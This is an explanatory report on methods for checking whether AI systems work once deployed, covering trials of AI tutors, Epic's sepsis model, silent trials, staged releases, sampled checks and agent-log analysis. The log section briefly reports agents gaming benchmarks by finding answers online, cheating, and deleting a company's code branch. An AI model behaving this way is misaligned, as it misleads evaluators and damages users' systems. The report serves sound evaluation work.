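In the third trial, at a US university, the tutor seems to have done harm. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. But Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations. To know which result to expect, a university would need to know who designed the tutor, how students used it and how the researchers measured learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, includes a trial with no clear effect, in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham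 had a short lesson in Esperanto. When tested without ChatGPT, those who could use it in the lesson did no better than those who could only browse the web.

Readers also have to check which effect a headline figure measures. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Khan, chose to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in Tennessee, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. A district can assign pupils to the programme, but some will leave it or take little part, so it should plan on the gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations that followed from assignment.

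### Guidelines for AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects advice on such problems into 33 guidelines. They rest on five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, statistics that support the conclusion, and work that outsiders can check. The guidelines include choosing a unit of randomisation that matches how people influence each other, monitoring whether the control group uses AI, and keeping the model version fixed.

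The most useful part may be a template for stating results, which makes them much harder to misuse than a claim like "AI improves care". Applied to the Kenyan trial, it gives roughly this statement: among patients with acute problems at a private clinic network around Nairobi between April and July 2025, assigning clinicians to a GPT-4o tool changed the odds of treatment failure within 14 days by a factor of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), compared with the same record system without the tool. Claims about rural clinics, public hospitals or other models need further evidence.

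One debatable piece of advice in the guidelines is to use a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about AI. In the 2025 Penda study, the reductions in history, diagnosis and treatment errors would still be significant, but the reduction in test-ordering errors (p = 0.034) would not. The stricter threshold sensibly protects against false positives, but it requires about 70% more participants. The Kenyan trial would have needed some 85,000 patients instead of 50,000 to detect an odds ratio of 0.77, and few organisations could run a trial of that size.

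A trial that keeps the model version fixed also can't test a strategy that includes the vendor's updates. Researchers who allow updates should at least record each one. The guidelines' developers say that nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

People often object that trials take too long. The Kenyan trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and a journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By then, models much stronger than GPT-4o were available. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark", not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. *Principles and Guidelines* concedes that AI develops faster than traditional experiments and offers no complete solution.

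One response is to run faster trials. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes three four-week trials of an AI tutor in English secondary schools. Teachers ran them with software that assigned pupils at random and analysed the results. Because the trials were short, they covered only revision of topics pupils had already studied and couldn't show whether any gain lasted.

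Researchers can also add new models to a trial that is already running. *StudentBench* (2026) gave students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and added new AI tutors as they became available. It found AI and human tutoring equivalent, but it counted differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, a margin almost as large as the whole gain in Sierra Leone.

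A third approach is to reuse data from an earlier trial. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a design called BRIDGE for models that flag high-risk patients, for example for extra breast screening. Researchers run the new model on patient records from the earlier trial. If the old and new models both flag a patient, that patient would have received the same care under either, so the earlier result also counts as evidence about the new model. The new trial mainly has to recruit patients whom only the new model flags.

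The saving from reusing data depends on how often the models agree. Of the 5% of mammograms that one breast cancer model rated riskiest, an earlier model with the same purpose had also flagged 46.6%. In simulated screening trials, reusing data cut the number of new participants by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million. But the overlap with a model trained to predict breast density instead of cancer was only 2.5%, so almost no data could have been reused.

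The method also requires that the two trials have similar patients, measure the same outcome in the same way, and lead to the same treatment when a model flags someone. Clinicians must also follow the models' recommendations. Penda's tool would fail that condition, since clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that the physicians reviewed. It would also be hard to tell whether two versions agree, because the tool gives written advice rather than a yes or no. BRIDGE is therefore promising for risk scores but much less so for chatbots and written advice.

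The objection about speed is strongest when model quality limits the result, but in several of these trials people's behaviour seems to have mattered at least as much. The physicians in Kenya approved of over 90% of the red-alert advice they reviewed, so a better model could have improved only a small part of it. In Tennessee, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default partway through the second year, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. A new model would make findings about such habits obsolete only if it also changed how people use the tool. This can happen. Within a year, many of METR's developers had gone from trying AI tools to refusing to work without them.

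## Testing on real cases without randomisation

A hospital that can't run a randomised trial can still test an AI system on real patients. It can run the system on old records, run it on live cases without showing anyone the output, release it in stages, or have staff check a random sample of its work after release. All four designs usually cost less than a trial. Without a randomly chosen comparison group, though, they can't reliably show whether patients do better with the system than without it. They also differ in which causes of the deployment gap they detect:

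| Cause of the gap | Records from a new site | Silent trial | Staged release | Sampled checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different inputs | Yes | Yes, including faults in live data | Yes | Yes |
| Reactions to the test | Tuning to public tests, but not attacks | Tuning to public tests, but not attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Averages that hide variation | With enough cases of each type | With enough cases of each type | Common failures only | Common failures only |
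| Scoring rules that miss the outcome | If the site defines the outcome itself | If staff follow up the outcome | If staff follow up the outcome | If a person can judge it from the record |
| Users | No | No | Yes | Only what the record shows |

### A sepsis model at a new hospital

To validate a model at a new site, researchers run it unchanged on a series of past patients there. They use only the predictions it would have made in time to be useful, and compare them with what happened.

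The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It is part of the medical records software that Epic Systems sells to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

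Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays. Defending the model, Epic's spokesperson told TechTarget that it would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and whether staff start to ignore them.

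Epic also objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It called the threshold low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The threshold objection is weak because the AUC covers all possible thresholds, so the choice of one can't explain the 0.63. A higher threshold would also have meant even more missed cases, though fewer false alarms. Later results suggest that the tuning objection is stronger.

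Much of the difference may have come from how Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and didn't give the model credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, only based on a different definition. The drop from at least 0.76 to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of a new hospital and a stricter scoring rule. Isolating the deployment gap would require scoring the model the same way in both evaluations.

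A later study from the same university found that the model was less accurate when only its earlier predictions were counted. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a test, the order can raise the risk score, and the resulting alert gives the doctor no new information. A hospital that reused Epic's definition on its own records could easily have missed this problem.

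Testing at one new site also can't show how a model will perform at all the others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

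### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can now train on data from their own past patients. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the company had also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

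| Site | AUC | Threshold needed (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the model performed about as well as the vendor had claimed. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan fell below that range, by 0.01. The old model, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The match was better probably partly because Epic and the researchers now used the same definition of sepsis. Local tuning probably helped too, but we can't tell how much from this study, because no site used the model without it. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites another example, a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth that had an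 AUC of only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries at a new site, and 0.75 after local refitting.

The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases (last column of the table). Catching 60% of the remaining 70% is only about 42% of all sepsis cases. Using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would catch even fewer.

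The new model was already sending alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so some predictions could have counted as correct only because of the alert. The sepsis rate didn't change after the launch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

The study also doesn't show whether patients benefit. However, ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which Epic's alerts sped up treatment. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that a review of such a model should examine whether clinicians acted on its alerts, ignored them or relied on them too much. Records made before the launch don't contain this information.

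More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Hurricane forecasts

Results on past data carry over better in some fields than in others. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that the center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, and that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

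Michael Lowry (September 2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports the model's results on the new storms of the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted their paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and was about as accurate on storm strength. Lowry's figures cover only part of one season, but the official forecasters could consult AI models themselves, which made them harder to beat.

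Storm forecasting avoids most of the causes of the deployment gap. The model gets the same kinds of weather observation in a test on past storms as in live use. The outcome is known within days, and forecasters always measure error as the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. No user has to describe the storm to the model or interpret its answer before someone scores it. A forecast also doesn't affect the storm's path, whereas spammers change their messages to get past a filter. The model could still do worse than it did in testing if a season is unusual, since the past may contain few similar storms.

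The advantage does not extend to outcomes that depend on people's decisions. Whether a better forecast saves lives depends on when officials order an evacuation and whether residents leave, and the forecast's error in kilometres does not measure either.

### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, a system runs on live cases in the place where it will be used, but the people making decisions don't see its output. Researchers then compare its predictions with what happened. *STEP* (2026) says developers should keep the system unchanged throughout the trial.

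*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out cases from the original data. When the team ran it silently on 523 kidneys at a Toronto children's hospital between August and December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney at its chosen threshold.

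The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but adjusting the model for both raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, while those in the silent trial were PNGs, and JPEG compression slightly changes an image's pixels. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.84.

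Kwong and colleagues retrained the model, then ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys because a fix that works on the data that revealed the problem may not work elsewhere. The AUC was 0.92, but the model still flagged almost half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery, because the team had chosen a threshold that would miss few of those that did.

Validation on old records might not have revealed the format problem if staff had exported the images as JPEGs. Silent trials are good at finding such faults in live data. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside medical records software, lists another problem that silent trials can uncover. Developers sometimes select cases using facts that emerge only later, for example by excluding patients who went home within a day, which nobody knows on admission.

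In a silent trial, nobody sees the predictions, so they can't influence the outcomes, whereas the predictions at the four sites in the sepsis study might have. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A silent trial is therefore much easier to run before a system is launched.

The main weakness of testing a system on real cases without acting on its output is that the test can't show how users would respond, such as whether a nurse would trust an alert or a surgeon would operate sooner. The method also works less well for AI agents. A company can record the first refund an agent would have issued, but the customer then replies to what a human employee did, so the rest of the agent's conversation never takes place. The test also reveals little about attacks, because attackers have no reason to probe a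 system whose output nobody uses.

Silent trials are becoming more common, and *STEP* cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the researchers who led the review say that there are no clear guidelines and that methods vary widely. Two hospitals that report a successful silent trial may therefore mean quite different things.

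### Staged release with stopping rules

A hospital can follow a silent trial with a limited release. An NHS chest X-ray project, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, began in shadow mode and used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says teams should also document tests on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before ending the silent stage.

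In a *staged release*, a few people use the system first, and more get it only if it does well enough. A *stopping rule*, set in advance, specifies the results that would halt the expansion. Suppose a clinic will accept serious errors in 1% of the notes its doctors sign after using a dictation tool. It gives the tool to a few doctors, has a colleague check their first 300 notes against the recordings, and halts the expansion if there are seven or more serious errors.

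| True error rate | Chance of stopping after 300 notes |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 39% |
| 4% | 96% |

The rule catches very bad tools but passes most tools with twice the acceptable error rate, so the next stage has to be larger. If the clinic checked up to 2,000 notes and stopped at the 31st serious error, it would stop a tool with a 2% error rate about 94% of the time and one with a 1% rate about 1% of the time.

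The clinic must also decide in advance when to calculate the error rate. If it stopped as soon as the running rate went above 1%, a single error in the first 99 notes would be enough to make it stop. A tool that exactly meets the 1% target has a 63% chance of making at least one error in those notes.

Unlike a silent trial, a staged release includes users, and it exposes fewer people to a problem than a full launch would. But the doctors who go first are often the keenest, like the electricity suppliers that joined Opower's programme early. The clinic can reduce this bias by choosing the first group at random, as Penda did in Kenya. Small stages can't rule out rare failures, as the rule of three shows, and harm that takes months to appear may not be noticed until after the last decision to expand.

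### Checking a sample after release

After release, a hospital has thousands of logged cases and too few staff to read them all. It could have a program score every case, but automatic scorers are often biased. It can correct the bias by having people check a random sample:

estimated error rate = program's rate on all cases + average of (human score − program's score) on the sample

Suppose the clinic produces 10,000 notes in a month, and the program flags serious errors in 6% of them. Doctors check 200 notes chosen at random, with these results:

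| | Doctor finds an error | Doctor finds none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program flags the note | 11 | 3 |
| Program doesn't flag it | 9 | 177 |

The doctors found errors in 20 of the 200 notes (10%), and the program flagged 14 (7%). The program's rate was therefore 3 points too low on the sample, and

estimated error rate = 6% + (10% − 7%) = 9%

The estimate is below the doctors' 10% because the sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged notes than the month as a whole (7% against 6%). Its margin of error is about 3.4 points, compared with 4.2 points for the doctors' figure alone. Using the program's scores reduces the margin of error by as much as having the doctors check about 100 more notes.

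This works only if the program and the doctors mostly agree. Here they disagreed on 12 notes, or 6%. If they disagreed on more than about 9%, the combined estimate would be less precise than the doctors' figure alone.

The sample must also come from all the notes, because a clinic that checked only flagged notes would find the program's false alarms but none of the errors it overlooked, about 450 a month in this example. The doctors have to repeat the check when the tool changes, because the program's bias can change with it, as happened with the Center for AI Safety's automated judge.

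Sampled checks can detect new kinds of input and gradual decline but, like small stages, they usually miss rare failures. Their results also depend on the quality of the doctors' judgement and of the record they read. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire AI models in practice, so it is unclear how often they do such checks.

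### Reading an agent's logs

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task. Its log records these steps, the agent's instructions and the final result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should read these logs as well as counting successes.

Reading an agent's logs can reveal undeserved failures as well as undeserved successes, such as when a web-browsing agent found the benchmark's answers online. A scoring bug in HCAST, a benchmark of mostly software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. CORE-Bench, on which agents reproduce the results of research papers, accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. In some evaluations, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. A company with better software around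 the same model might avoid many of these errors.

Kirgis and colleagues found that mistakes and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had lowered leading agents' rate of five successes in a row by nearly 50%, so a deployer who relied on the published benchmark would have underestimated these agents. In the logs, they also found failures that would probably be catastrophic in real use. The scores had hidden these failures because an agent that makes a typing error and one that deletes a whole branch of a company's code both score zero.

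Kirgis and colleagues advise choosing the purpose of the analysis before starting. If the aim is to find rare disasters, such as a deleted database, the search should be broad, because people can easily dismiss a few false alarms. If the aim is to estimate how often agents cheat, false alarms matter as much as missed cases.

Companies can read logs from real use in the same way, which costs less than running more tests. But another language model usually has to do most of the reading, and its ratings need the same correction as any other automatic score. A log also ends when the agent stops, so it doesn't show what happened afterwards, such as whether a customer caught the right flight.

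### Self-driving cars and operating domains

Developers of self-driving cars limit their claims to an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. It might cover certain streets in one city, up to a certain speed, in any weather except snow. A safety record from those streets doesn't support a claim about mountain roads in winter.

Safety data need careful interpretation even within a single domain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines three kinds of evidence, including state and federal reports. California has published how often self-driving cars under test handed control back to a human or had a human take over. Companies choose their own routes and cars, so a low figure may only reflect easy roads, and the state says the reports aren't meant for comparing companies. The US road safety regulator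 collects reports of crashes, but not the miles driven. A company with more cars can have more crashes even if each car is safer.

The third kind of evidence is the strongest, because it compares crashes per mile with those of human drivers in similar conditions. Suppose company A has 20 crashes in 10 million miles on city streets, where human drivers would have 30. Company B has 10 crashes in 10 million miles on motorways, where human drivers would have five. Company B has half as many crashes as company A, but twice as many as human drivers would have on the same roads, while company A has a third fewer.

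Lin and colleagues cite a study that made this kind of comparison for 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with no human driver. That many miles can be enough to compare common crashes but not deaths. If human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, by the rule of three a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars are no worse. Outsiders also depend on the company for the most important number, the miles driven, because only the company has complete records.

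Other AI systems could also use operating domains. A clinic might allow its dictation tool only for consultations in English between one doctor and one adult patient, with a desk microphone, and have staff type up the rest. This turns an untested assumption about future cases into a rule the clinic can enforce, but the clinic also has to report how many cases fall outside the domain. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, needs a blood count in the first hour, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan fell outside that limit.

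### Stating the limits of a claim

Published results seldom contain enough detail for a deployer to work out where they apply. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

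Raman and colleagues propose that designers publish a *BenchmarkCard* with each benchmark, listing the assumptions behind its score. (An earlier format for describing benchmarks has the same name.) The designers state who wrote the cases, whether the cases contain all the necessary information, whether there is one message or a conversation, who makes the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. Each deployer then notes which assumptions hold locally. Similar questions work for a validation study, such as the one of Epic's second model:

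| Question | In the study | At another hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model tuned locally? | Yes, at all four sites | Only if the hospital does it |
| Which sepsis cases count? | Not those in the first hour without a blood count | Depends on how fast the laboratory is |
| What counts as sepsis? | The consensus definition, applied by computer | May differ from the doctors' own judgement |
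| Who makes the final decision? | The study scores only the model's predictions | Doctors and nurses |
| What outcome does the score measure? | Predicting sepsis before it starts | Survival matters more |

A claim that states its limits might read: "At four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025, the locally tuned model had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of eligible cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. We left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, and did not test the model without tuning or measure its effect on survival." This is longer than "AUC up to 0.92", but a hospital can check each part against its own situation.

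Raman and colleagues also propose a procedure for those checks, called *staged evaluation*. The deployer compares the card with its own setting and collects local data on the assumptions about inputs and conversations. It tests those assumptions and improves the system where performance drops. It then ranks the assumptions about people's decisions and health, and tests the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials. This order saves money because a system that can't handle local inputs never reaches an expensive trial.

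They argue that a few local samples are enough to test the assumptions about inputs. That may be true for a failure as large as the one in Toronto, where the model flagged every kidney. But if a system gets 90% of 50 local cases right, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a substantial loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. They also say practitioners can safely deploy a system once the remaining gap is small enough, which is too strong a claim for systems whose rare failures could kill someone. Nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards lead to better decisions. Reuel and colleagues note that people have rarely adopted forms they have to fill in by hand, so their own tool gathers most of its information automatically from published sources. It can't gather unpublished information, such as how often doctors act on an alert.
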